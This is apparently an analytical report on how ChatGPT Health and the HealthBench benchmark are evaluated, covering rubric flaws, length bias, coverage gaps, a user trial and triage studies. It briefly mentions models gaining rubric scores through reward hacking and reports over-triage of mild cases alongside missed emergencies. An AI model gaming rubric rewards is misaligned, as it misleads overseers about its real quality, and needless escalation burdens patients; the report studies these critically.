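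In one chest-pain case, Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. The reply scored 0.51 because the translated rubric came from a Brazilian conversation and required Brazilian emergency numbers. It scored 0.84 with the rubric adapted for Japan. Of the 54 replies from all 18 models, none met the translated criterion about calling an ambulance, while 48 met the Japanese version.

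This criticism applies mainly to translating HealthBench, not to the original, where asking for Brazilian numbers in a Brazilian conversation makes sense. The criticism also matters less for ChatGPT Health's records feature, which works only in the United States. But the study shows that a ranking of models can look stable even when many of the individual judgments it is based on are wrong.

### Longer answers collect more points

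OpenAI estimates that longer replies score about 3 points higher on the full benchmark for every 500 extra characters. *KMed-31B Technical Report* uses a rate of almost 4 points for HealthBench Hard.

An adjustment of this size can change a ranking. Before the adjustment, KMed-31B, a medical model, scored higher on HealthBench Hard than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 when all three answered without reasoning first. Its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. After the adjustment, KMed-31B scored 25, below Claude Opus 5 at 32 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.

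Some of the extra length is useful. *MDIA* reports that its system's answers to HealthBench Professional averaged 0.47 when they were shorter than 2,000 characters and 0.68 at 2,000 to 3,000 characters. Very short answers left out things that physicians wanted. Answers of 4,000 to 5,000 characters averaged 0.71, only 0.03 more than those of 2,000 to 3,000.

Longer responses also make more claims, each of which could be false, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* points out. The findings of Farrow and colleagues suggest that the rubrics will often fail to detect a new error, leaving the model's score unchanged.

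OpenAI's newer, length-adjusted scores are a clear improvement, but they add points for brevity even when a short answer is dangerous. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* avoids this by giving dangerous answers no credit for being short.

### OpenAI's several roles

OpenAI wrote HealthBench with physicians it recruited, supplies the grader, trains many of the models tested, and publishes their scores. OrthoAtlanta reports that some experts objected to OpenAI grading its own models. This arrangement would be a problem in a drug trial and deserves attention here too, but critics might suspect OpenAI of things it is not known to have done.

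Feedback from the same network of physicians informed the training of OpenAI's models. OpenAI hoped that HealthBench Hard would be "a worthy target for model improvements for months to come", in the words of STAT News. So the company intended to improve its models' performance on this kind of question, and the physicians' feedback could have raised the models' scores even if the training data contained no HealthBench conversations.

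The claim that OpenAI trained its models on HealthBench, or rewarded them for satisfying its rubrics, is conjecture. Both are technically possible, and Farrow and colleagues cite two projects that raised HealthBench scores by using rubrics as rewards, but OpenAI does not appear to have said that it did either. It also put a "canary string" in the data, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the benchmark and keep it out of training. This suggests that OpenAI did not plan to train on HealthBench, although it doesn't prove that no copies ended up in the training data.

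The 2026 Japanese study offers a check on whether HealthBench favors OpenAI's models, because a Qwen model graded the answers. Two Anthropic models scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, even with the translated original rubrics. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.556 and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.497. The study covered only 79 conversations, all in Japanese, so it can't rule out a small advantage for OpenAI's models, but its results make it hard to argue that the rubrics are rigged in their favor.

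Publishing the data was the best thing OpenAI could do about its conflict of interest. Outsiders can use the data to check whether the grading favors OpenAI's models. But they can't see how OpenAI trained those models, so it is much harder to check whether training prepared them for the test.

### Which uses of the scores survive

HealthBench remains useful for tracking large improvements. GPT-5 thinking scored 35 points higher than GPT-4o. At OpenAI's rate for the effect of length on scores, length alone could explain this gap only if GPT-5 thinking's answers were almost 6,000 characters longer, or about 1,000 words. A bias of the size that Pombal and colleagues found would also be far too small to explain it. GPT-5 thinking is almost certainly better than GPT-4o at answering health questions.

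It is also useful for ranking models, provided that the same grader marks all of them, their answers are similar in length and the gap is more than a few points. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.7 points higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking, but an extra 120 characters per answer, about two short sentences, would be enough to account for that.

A claim that a model is safe needs different evidence. A model could score 100% on HealthBench and still recommend a fatal dose if the physician who wrote the rubric didn't think to check the dose. The wider human review that Nadkarni called for in 2025 would have to include physicians who read many complete answers and look for any serious error, including errors the rubrics don't list.

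## Does HealthBench test what people do with ChatGPT Health?

HealthBench contains thousands of questions that members of the public might type into ChatGPT. Few of them involve the tasks that OpenAI advertised for ChatGPT Health, and none involve a connected medical record. HealthBench also gives the model a prewritten conversation, whereas real users have to decide what to mention and what to do with the answer. In a large trial of older chatbots, people using the chatbots named a relevant condition about a third as often as the chatbots did on their own.

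### The advertised tasks

*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of what HealthBench contains. All four authors work at Apple, whose Health app is one of the sources ChatGPT Health can read. They used GPT-5.2 to label each conversation by who was asking, what they wanted and what data they supplied. It labelled 3,692 of the 5,000 conversations as coming from consumers and the rest as coming from health professionals.

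The table compares those 3,692 conversations with the four tasks that OpenAI named in January, and with the use of connected records.

| Use of ChatGPT Health | Closest matches in HealthBench | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining lab results | 52 ask what a test result means; 82 include lab results | Small |
| Preparing questions for an appointment | No such label; 33 ask for help drafting a message and 30 are miscellaneous administrative requests | Unclear |
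| Interpreting wearable data | 1 includes wearable data | Almost none |
| Summarizing care instructions | 23 ask for a summary of a document | Very small |
| Using long, incomplete or outdated records | 17 include text copied from a record; none connect to one | None for connected records |

Even if all 63 drafting and administrative requests were about appointments, the four advertised tasks would account for only 139 conversations, less than 3% of HealthBench. These counts are approximate, since Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 chose the same detailed purpose for only 73% of the conversations. But the true count would have to be roughly ten times higher for the advertised tasks to make up a quarter of the benchmark.

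Lab results are the best covered of the four, but the 52 requests to interpret a test make up only about 1% of the benchmark. A model could fail all of them and its overall score would hardly change. OpenAI's "health data tasks" theme is much larger, so most of its conversations probably come from clinicians or ask for something else. Those conversations can test whether a model reads a lab result correctly, but not whether a patient would understand the explanation.

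HealthBench Professional doesn't fill the gap, because OpenAI drew its 525 cases from clinicians' chats, as *MDIA* reports.

The low coverage matters less for some tasks than for others. In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a commentary for family physicians, Lin lists preparing questions for a visit and summarizing test results among the low-stakes uses where chatbots can help. A poor list of questions does little harm if the patient is about to see a doctor. A summary of care instructions is riskier because a patient who has just left the hospital may follow it without rereading the original.

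Some of the skills HealthBench measures should also carry over to ChatGPT Health. A model that can explain asthma in plain words can probably explain a cholesterol result too, provided it uses the right number and compares it with the right earlier results.

HealthBench covers symptoms much better. Of the consumer conversations, 1,384 (37.5%) are about symptoms, including 392 that ask how urgently to seek care and 311 that ask about possible causes. Another 729 are about medications. The benchmark therefore concentrates on questions close to diagnosis and treatment, although OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for either. This is still useful evidence, because people will ask a chatbot about their symptoms despite the disclaimer.

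### Wearable data

Rajkomar and colleagues also examined two public sets of test questions about wearable data from Google's Fitbit, with 3,271 prompts in total about sleep and fitness. The median prompt has 659 words in the sleep set and 414 in the fitness set, compared with 16 for the consumer conversations in HealthBench, which leaves little room for data that a model could misread.

ChatGPT Health may have to work with far more information. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, gave it ten years of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked it to grade his heart health. It gave him an F. According to his column, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), his doctor disagreed and said his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurance probably wouldn't even pay for an extra fitness test to prove the AI wrong.

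Fowler thought the grade came from several misinterpretations of the watch data, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT Health gave inconsistent, inaccurate interpretations of Apple Health data*. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* reports that ChatGPT Health also forgot his age, gender and recent vital signs.

This is one man's experience with the January version, and asking for a letter grade invites an overconfident answer. His experience doesn't show how often ChatGPT Health misreads wearable data, or whether the models OpenAI introduced in July do better. But HealthBench was very unlikely to reveal the problem. In a typical test question, the user would state a resting heart rate and ask whether it was normal. In his case, ChatGPT Health had to find the relevant measurements among millions, judge which ones were reliable, and keep track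 of whose they were.

### Incomplete and outdated records

OpenAI warned in July that a connected record may still list a drug the user no longer takes. For example, a man with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, might stop taking his prescribed blood thinner because of nosebleeds and tell nobody. If he later asks ChatGPT whether he should worry about a stroke, it might rely on his outdated record and reply that his blood thinner greatly reduces the risk. That would be a good answer for someone still taking the drug, but it would be dangerous for him because he is no longer protected.

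A self-contained test question can't reveal this failure. If the conversation states that the user takes a blood thinner, that is true for the purposes of the test. The physician who writes the rubric has no other information about him and would probably award points for the reassuring reply. To catch the error, a test needs both a record and a separate account of what is true, so that the two can differ. The rubric could then award points for asking whether he still takes the drug.

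HealthBench's context-seeking conversations test a related skill, but an outdated entry is harder to notice than a missing one because it looks like an answer.

OpenAI's remedy is to let users review their listed conditions and medications, remove old entries and add missing ones. It also tells them to check important details against the original source. This should help people who do it, but someone with fifteen prescriptions, some stopped and restarted by different specialists, may not know which entries are right.

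Connected records can also be useful. OpenAI quotes an early user named Blake, who had several overlapping health problems. ChatGPT arranged Blake's diagnoses, scans and surgery notes into a timeline and wrote summaries to share with a physical therapist. HealthBench can't measure either this benefit or the risk.

Other benchmarks give some idea of how well models handle long records. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) uses 385 dialogues generated from hospital records. Models were 13 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the longest quarter of cases than on the shortest quarter. The longer cases also tended to involve sicker patients, so length may not fully explain the drop.

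*EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) tests 24 models on series of questions about patients' discharge summaries, which hospitals write when a patient leaves. The models had more trouble identifying the evidence for an answer than giving the answer. Errors compounded over a conversation, and models that did well on single questions didn't reliably do well in conversations. This last result is a reason for caution about HealthBench, because it scores only one reply per conversation.

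Neither benchmark tests ChatGPT Health, and both use records from the same hospital database. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) comes closer to testing a personal health assistant because it tests whether a model remembers a patient's history, but it leaves out lab reports, prescriptions and wearable signals. These studies make it more plausible that ChatGPT Health has problems with connected records, but they don't show how common those problems are.

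People with long medical records are also poorly represented in HealthBench. Only 70 of the consumer conversations identify the patient as 65 or older, and 297 are about managing an existing condition. The first figure undercounts older patients because most conversations don't give an age. But a model can't adjust its advice to an age that nobody mentions, whereas a connected record would normally include the patient's age.

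### Health questions in other conversations

More than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the dedicated health space. In the January design, information from that space never reached a user's other chats, so ChatGPT held most of these conversations without the connected records. HealthBench was a better match for them than it first appears, because its short questions also come without a record and may resemble what early users mostly asked.

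The July redesign weakened that match because ChatGPT can now use connected information anywhere, with the user's permission. OpenAI's examples include choosing a restaurant for someone with a dietary restriction and planning a weekend for someone with a recent injury. The user may not think of these as health questions, so ChatGPT has to recognize that the record is relevant.

Suppose a woman with advanced kidney disease asks for a week of healthy dinners. Spinach, beans and baked potatoes would be fine for most people, but they are high in potassium, which her kidneys may not be able to remove. By Rajkomar and colleagues' labels, only five of the 3,692 consumer conversations in HealthBench are not about health. A model that failed to connect her dinners with her kidney disease would therefore lose almost no points on the benchmark.

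A model can also make the opposite mistake and bring up irrelevant information from a user's records. If she asks for a film recommendation, mentioning her old depression diagnosis is intrusive, even if every word is accurate. HealthBench has no records for a model to draw on, so it can't test for this mistake.

### MentalHealthBench

OpenAI has already built a benchmark for mental health, an area that it thought existing tests covered badly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), most evaluations of AI in mental health had focused on emergencies and used "broad, predefined criteria", which left it unclear how models handled the full range of conversations, such as those about everyday stress, a difficult relationship or supporting a friend. OpenAI developed MentalHealthBench with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and published it on September 23, eight months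 after it announced ChatGPT Health.

The quoted criticism does not name HealthBench, and only part of it would apply. HealthBench has individual rubrics as well as broad criteria, but it does include few mental health emergencies. Rajkomar and colleagues count 261 consumer conversations about mental health, of which 79 concern the period after childbirth and only 12 a suicidal crisis. A model's overall HealthBench score is therefore weak evidence of how it responds to someone who is suicidal.

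*HealthBench-Psych* (2026), made outside OpenAI, addresses the same gap. It is a clinician-reviewed selection of HealthBench's mental health conversations, on which developers can score a model separately. Someone could make a similar selection for lab results, but not for wearable data, because HealthBench has only one consumer conversation that includes it.

Transluce, a nonprofit research group, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. In August 2026 it reported that newer models respond much better to people in obvious crisis but still sometimes respond poorly in less clear-cut situations, such as roleplay about suicide. To make the simulated users more realistic, Transluce used anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use their chatbots for support. The two companies and Google DeepMind also gave it special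 access to study how the models that evaluators usually test differ from consumer apps, a comparison that ChatGPT Health also needs.

### A trial with real people

Even a realistic simulation may not predict what people do with a chatbot. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial, led from the University of Oxford, that tested this.

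The participants were 1,298 adults in the UK, recruited between August and October 2024. Each read up to two of ten short medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They then chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

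Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. These participants were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

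Much of the loss had already happened by the time the chatbot replied. The table shows how often each model mentioned a relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full scenario | Talking with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants often left out information the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the first message was incomplete in 16. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

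The rest of the loss came after the chatbot replied. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but only about a third of participants' final answers included one. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.2 conditions, of which 34% were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

Lin, writing about this trial, thinks chatbots most need to get better at asking about missing symptoms. HealthBench's rubrics can reward a model for asking, but nobody in HealthBench answers the model's questions or chooses among its suggestions. A model could therefore earn every point for communication even if real users still misunderstood it.

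### Can a benchmark predict how users will do?

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two cheaper kinds of test would have predicted their results. For one, they gave the models 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

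Then they replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Their answers also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. How hard a scenario was for simulated patients was only weakly related to how hard it was for real people, and for naming conditions there was no relationship.

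The trial didn't test HealthBench, which OpenAI published seven months after data collection ended. HealthBench might predict users' results better than MedQA does, because its open-ended conversations are closer to real use than exam questions are. But it is less interactive than the simulated patients, which replied to the chatbot and still predicted users' results poorly. There is no good reason to assume that a high HealthBench score means users will make good decisions.

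The main reason not to apply the trial's percentages to ChatGPT Health is that the trial tested older models. GPT-4o scored 32 on HealthBench, while every model that could plausibly have powered ChatGPT Health in January scored at least 47. Newer models may ask better questions and put the most likely condition first. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

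The participants also had no symptoms and earned £2.25 for the study, so they had less reason to read carefully than a patient in pain. When a chatbot asked a follow-up question, they could answer only from the scenario, while a patient can press where it hurts and report what happens. However, a frightened patient may think less clearly than a paid volunteer.

Connected records might help too. The scenarios included long-term conditions and other medical history, which ChatGPT Health could look up if the user forgot to mention them. It couldn't look up a headache that started an hour ago. So records could reduce how much information was lost between the user and the model, as happened in the trial, but would do much less to get the model's answer across to the user.

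Bean and colleagues recommend testing medical chatbots with real users before public release. OpenAI had a chance to do this with people's own records during early access, but in July it gave no figures on how often users understood the answers or made better decisions because of them.

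## What did independent tests of triage advice find?

The most publicized test of ChatGPT Health was of triage, the decision about how urgently a person needs care. In February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai reported that the product advised less urgent care than patients needed in 52% of emergencies. Most of these errors came from a single asthma case, and ChatGPT Health made none in four textbook emergencies that the researchers added later. When another team gave the original cases to other models, the error rate varied widely with the format of the question and answer. ChatGPT Health did have a serious weakness in triage in January, but nobody has shown that it missed half of all emergencies.

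### How the Mount Sinai study worked

Ashwin Ramaswamy, a urology instructor at Mount Sinai's medical school, led the study *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, for a total of 60 vignettes. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added objective data such as lab results, vital signs and examination findings.

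The researchers then varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance or transportation made care hard to get. Each detail had two options, so each vignette had 16 variants, and the full set had 960 prompts. Team members entered the prompts into the live product from January 9 to 11, 2026, starting a new conversation for each one.

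Three physicians on the team independently decided how urgent each case was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. They had four levels to choose from:

- **A:** monitor the problem at home
- **B:** see a doctor in the next few weeks
- **C:** see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- **D:** go to the emergency room now

The physicians agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). They accepted only one triage level for 30 vignettes and either of two neighboring levels for the other 30, which were borderline cases.

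Each prompt asked ChatGPT Health for a short explanation, one letter from A to D and a confidence rating. The prompt instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. The prompt also asked what "these results" might mean, although half of the vignettes contained no results.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used a fixed format, which let researchers score 960 answers without interpreting them. But the format also prevented ChatGPT Health from asking about missing symptoms or drawing on a user's records, so the study didn't test the feature that sets the product apart from ordinary ChatGPT. In the published peer reviews, one reviewer objected that real patients don't write such prompts and suggested letting the product answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues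 kept the format, acknowledged that they had tried no other wording, and reframed the study as a stress test.

### Where the 52% comes from

Only 4 of the 60 vignettes were clear emergencies, for which the physicians accepted no answer but D. These vignettes describe two patients, one with a worsening asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Each patient's case had two versions, and the researchers tested 16 variants of each version, which gave them 64 responses.

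A reviewer thought this was too few for the study's main claim, so the researchers tested four textbook emergencies on January 27, which gave them another 128 responses. The table shows how often ChatGPT Health advised less urgent care than the emergency room.

| Emergency | Symptoms and history only | With objective data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 28 of 32 |
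| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 32 |
| Anaphylaxis (severe allergic reaction) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 32 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 32 |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 32 |

The headline figure of 51.6% (33 of 64 responses) comes from the first two rows. All six rows together give 17% (33 of 192). The researchers do not report the 17%, which is calculated from their figures.

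That figure is no better than 52% as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health missed real emergencies, because both numbers depend on which patients the researchers chose. The headline rate would have been 0% if they had started with stroke and anaphylaxis, and 88% if they had used only asthma. The researchers also tested the textbook cases more than two weeks after the others, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

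The large number of responses makes the evidence look stronger than it is. For 64 independent cases, the margin of error around 52% would be about 12 percentage points either way. But sending 16 nearly identical messages about one asthma attack is more like asking about the same patient 16 times. The answers are good evidence that ChatGPT Health was consistently wrong about that patient, but very weak evidence about emergencies in general. The reviewer made a similar point in the second round of review, writing that the product "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations hardly affect its answers.

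The researchers also classed 12 scenarios as borderline between C and D, including suspected appendicitis and bleeding in the upper digestive tract. ChatGPT Health gave an acceptable answer in 99.5% of the 384 responses to these scenarios. A stricter panel might have sent some of these patients to the emergency room, so the rate of missed emergencies depends partly on how the physicians classified the scenarios.

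The headlines left out most of this. Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) and Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* both read as if the miss rate applied to every kind of emergency, though both articles later mention that the product handled textbook cases well.

### What went wrong with the two patients

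In one test case, a 36-year-old with asthma has been wheezing for 12 hours, and four uses of a rescue inhaler have brought only partial relief. In the fuller version, the patient can blow out air at only about 60% of their personal best, and their blood carbon dioxide is slightly high, which suggests that their breathing is starting to fail. ChatGPT Health identified the high carbon dioxide as an early warning sign. But it then reassured the patient, often because they could still speak in full sentences, and usually recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

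ChatGPT Health's mistakes with the diabetic patient are odder. When the message contained only symptoms, it told the patient to go to the emergency room all 16 times. When the message included lab results that confirmed ketoacidosis, it advised waiting in 5 of 16 responses, even though it named the condition. In some of its explanations, it cited normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring.

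This matters for a product that can fetch a user's lab results, since a few normal values might cause it to miss a dangerous one. But five responses about one patient don't establish a pattern, and across the study's 30 vignettes with one correct triage level, accuracy was higher with objective data (77.9%) than without it (54.6%).

Doctors disagree about whether the asthma case was an emergency. Ramaswamy told NBC News that anyone with medical training would send the patient to the emergency room, as quoted in Medical Economics. Fraile Navarro and colleagues repeated part of the study at Macquarie University in Sydney and report that the physician who audited their results disagreed. The physicians who judged replies for HealthBench also often disagreed about emergency referrals.

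The objection is most persuasive for the version without objective data, which gave ChatGPT Health no carbon dioxide reading. Excluding that version, the product still under-triaged the two patients in 18 of 48 responses (38%). "Within 24 to 48 hours" could also mean waiting two days, which is a long time for someone whose inhaler has stopped working properly.

A user could not have spotted wrong advice from ChatGPT Health's confidence ratings, which averaged 79% when the advice was right and 76% when it was wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found no significant link between confidence and accuracy among responses to the same vignette.

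### Too much caution in mild cases

ChatGPT Health also recommended seeing a doctor in 83 of the 128 responses (64.8%) about patients who could safely stay at home. The responses covered four scenarios: a sore throat, harmless palpitations, blood in the urine after exercise, and bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult. The rectal bleeding scenario accounted for 31 of the 83 errors. Telling someone with rectal bleeding to see a doctor is reasonable, even if guidelines allow them to wait.

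Objective data reduced over-triage, meaning advice more urgent than necessary, from 95.3% to 34.4% of responses about these mild cases. ChatGPT Health seems to have used normal results sensibly when the patient was well, but similar reassurance may have contributed to its mistakes with the diabetic patient.

According to the study's supplement, 35 of the 160 responses (21.9%) about patients who needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours sent them to the emergency room. This contradicts Healthcare Brew's report that the product sent nobody there unnecessarily. An unnecessary emergency room visit is safer than a missed emergency, but it can be expensive and frightening, and a product that sent everyone there would be useless for triage.

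### When a friend plays down the symptoms

In borderline cases, telling ChatGPT Health that someone close to the user had said not to worry made it more likely to depart from its baseline advice. It did so in 32 of 240 responses with this remark (13.3%), compared with 8 of 240 without it (3.3%), a fourfold difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 11.7, but that figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases.

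Of the 40 changes, 21 were toward less urgent care and 19 toward more urgent care. Most also stayed within the range that the physicians had accepted, since only 3 of the 480 borderline responses fell below it. In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, the under-triage rate was 13.4% with the remark and 17.9% without it, a difference that chance could explain. So the remark made the advice less consistent, but the study gives little reason to think that it made the advice more dangerous.

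The researchers found no significant effect of race, gender or barriers to care. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 17.0% of responses about Black patients and 14.3% of those about white patients, and there were too few errors to rule out a real difference.

### The suicide-crisis banner

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The researchers tested the banner with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, five of which they added on January 27 at a reviewer's suggestion. Each scenario had two versions, and each version had 16 variants, for a total of 224 responses. The banner appeared in 41 of them (18%), and it never appeared for 10 of the 14 versions.

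When a patient described suicidal thoughts and a possible method, the banner appeared all 16 times, but it never appeared after the researchers added normal lab results to the same case. This difference is especially hard to defend because normal lab results don't make a suicidal person any safer.

Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, said in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", appearing more reliably for patients in less danger. The data only weakly support this. Alerts appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) about patients who mentioned a method and 23 of 96 (24%) about patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method. Within each group, all the alerts came from a single scenario. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote in their reply to the reviewers that they found no systematic relationship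 with severity. The alerts are better described as erratic than inverted, which is still a serious fault in a safety feature.

A missing banner doesn't mean the written advice was poor. In the two psychiatric scenarios with a single correct urgency level, ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in only 1 of 64 responses.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI welcomed independent research but rejected the study's design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". Medical Economics reports that the company objected to the lack of follow-up questions and stressed that only a limited number of people had access to ChatGPT Health and that it was still improving safety and reliability before a wider release. Pulse reports that OpenAI also said it continuously updates the model.

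The point about limited access is fair. Mount Sinai's publicity wrongly stated that about 40 million people were using ChatGPT Health every day. OpenAI's figure was for health questions to ChatGPT as a whole, and it predates ChatGPT Health.

The argument about follow-up questions is also reasonable, but OpenAI published no triage results from longer conversations to support it. The argument partly applies to HealthBench too, because HealthBench also stops after one reply.

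Ramaswamy and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the artificial format. They argue that their complete, well-organized cases were probably easier than real messages, so ChatGPT Health would be unlikely to do better with actual patients. The Oxford trial of older chatbots gives this some support, because its participants often left out important symptoms. But a follow-up question might bring out the detail that makes an emergency obvious. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for ChatGPT Health, and the researchers accept in their reply to the reviewers that only a direct test could settle it.

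### The Macquarie replication

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much the format matters. ChatGPT Health wasn't available where they worked, so they gave the baseline variant of all 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the original prompt and three alternatives. In two of the alternatives, an AI model rewrote the case as a patient might describe it, without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the result.

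| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged | Acceptable advice across all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 16.7% | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% | 80.6% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50.0% | 78.7% |
| Patient's own style | One letter only | 20.8% | 84.4% |

The four emergency vignettes are the same ones that produced Mount Sinai's 52% figure. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged in 8 of 48 responses, all about the asthma patient without objective data. They sent the diabetic patient to the emergency room every time.

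The advice behind the 50% in the third row was much less alarming than that figure, which looks as bad as the original headline. To score free-text answers, two AI judges converted each one into a letter. Whenever they rated an answer to an emergency case below D, they gave it a C. But for the asthma patient without objective data, the models recommended being seen the same day, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency room. For the diabetic patient without lab results, they advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, and going to the emergency room if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them.

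The four-level scale has no letter for "today". The judges also had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore advice that began with "if", so they chose C. A patient who followed the whole answer might be in an emergency room within hours. But a conditional answer is not quite as safe as a plain instruction to go, because some patients would miss the "if" or misjudge whether it applied to them.

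After the replication, Fraile Navarro and colleagues also withdrew a claim of their own. In an earlier version of the paper, they had tested five models on 17 scenarios they wrote themselves, and the models did 6.4 percentage points better with patient-style messages than under exam-like rules. They concluded that natural interaction "rescues" triage performance. With Mount Sinai's own cases, performance was 3.1 points worse with patient-style messages and free-text answers than with the original prompt. They now say the evidence doesn't support their earlier claim in general. They also changed the title, in which they had blamed "evaluation format, not model capability", to read "not only model capability".

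This reversal weakens the idea that ChatGPT Health would have passed if the researchers had written to it like patients. It doesn't address OpenAI's point about follow-up questions, because each model still gave just one reply. Of the free-text replies, 60% made the urgency depend on missing information, and 37% included a direct question to the patient, which nobody answered.

Another limit is that the models wrote a new answer for each format, so some of the variation may reflect real changes in their advice rather than in how the judges scored it. Only one physician checked the rewritten cases and audited the judges, and each model answered most prompts only twice. The models were also not ChatGPT Health, which had under-triaged one of the four baseline prompts, or 25%. That rate is closer to the models' 17% than the headline 52% is, but four responses are far too few for a useful comparison.

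A test of another health product suggests that the format alone doesn't explain ChatGPT Health's results. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran all 960 prompts on OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that looks up medical literature. OpenEvidence under-triaged emergencies in 12.5% of responses, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health, and remarks that played down the symptoms had no significant effect on it. It also over-triaged 68.0% of mild cases and declined to choose a level for 65 prompts.

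Two of the Mount Sinai researchers also worked on this study, so it isn't a fully independent check. But both products were tested on the same cases, and one missed four times as many emergencies, so some of the difference must come from ChatGPT Health or the model behind it in January.

### Psychiatric emergencies in 15 chatbots

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) studied psychiatric emergencies, which lab results seldom reveal. They wrote 112 psychiatric cases with the help of an AI model and gave them to 15 models from eight companies, mostly in March and April 2026. The cases had four levels of urgency, similar to Mount Sinai's, except that level B meant an assessment within a week.

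In 415 responses to emergency cases, the models under-triaged 23 times (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The rate was 8.1% when measured against the ratings of 50 clinicians instead of the researchers' own labels.

Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. The models were most accurate in emergencies, at 94%, and least accurate in the B cases, at 20%.

Mount Sinai had found almost the reverse, with 93% accuracy for B cases and 48% for emergencies. Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, said in Mount Sinai's press release that language models are "least safe at the clinical extremes". The psychiatric results don't fit that generalization, which describes ChatGPT Health's answers to a small set of cases in January and may not apply to language models as a group.

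Both studies did find cases where a model advised waiting because a familiar warning sign was absent. When the psychiatric models missed an emergency, their responses often noted that the patient was deteriorating badly but cited the lack of a sign such as active suicidal intent or violence. ChatGPT Health gave a similar reason in the case of the asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences, though a patient can be in danger before the best-known sign appears.

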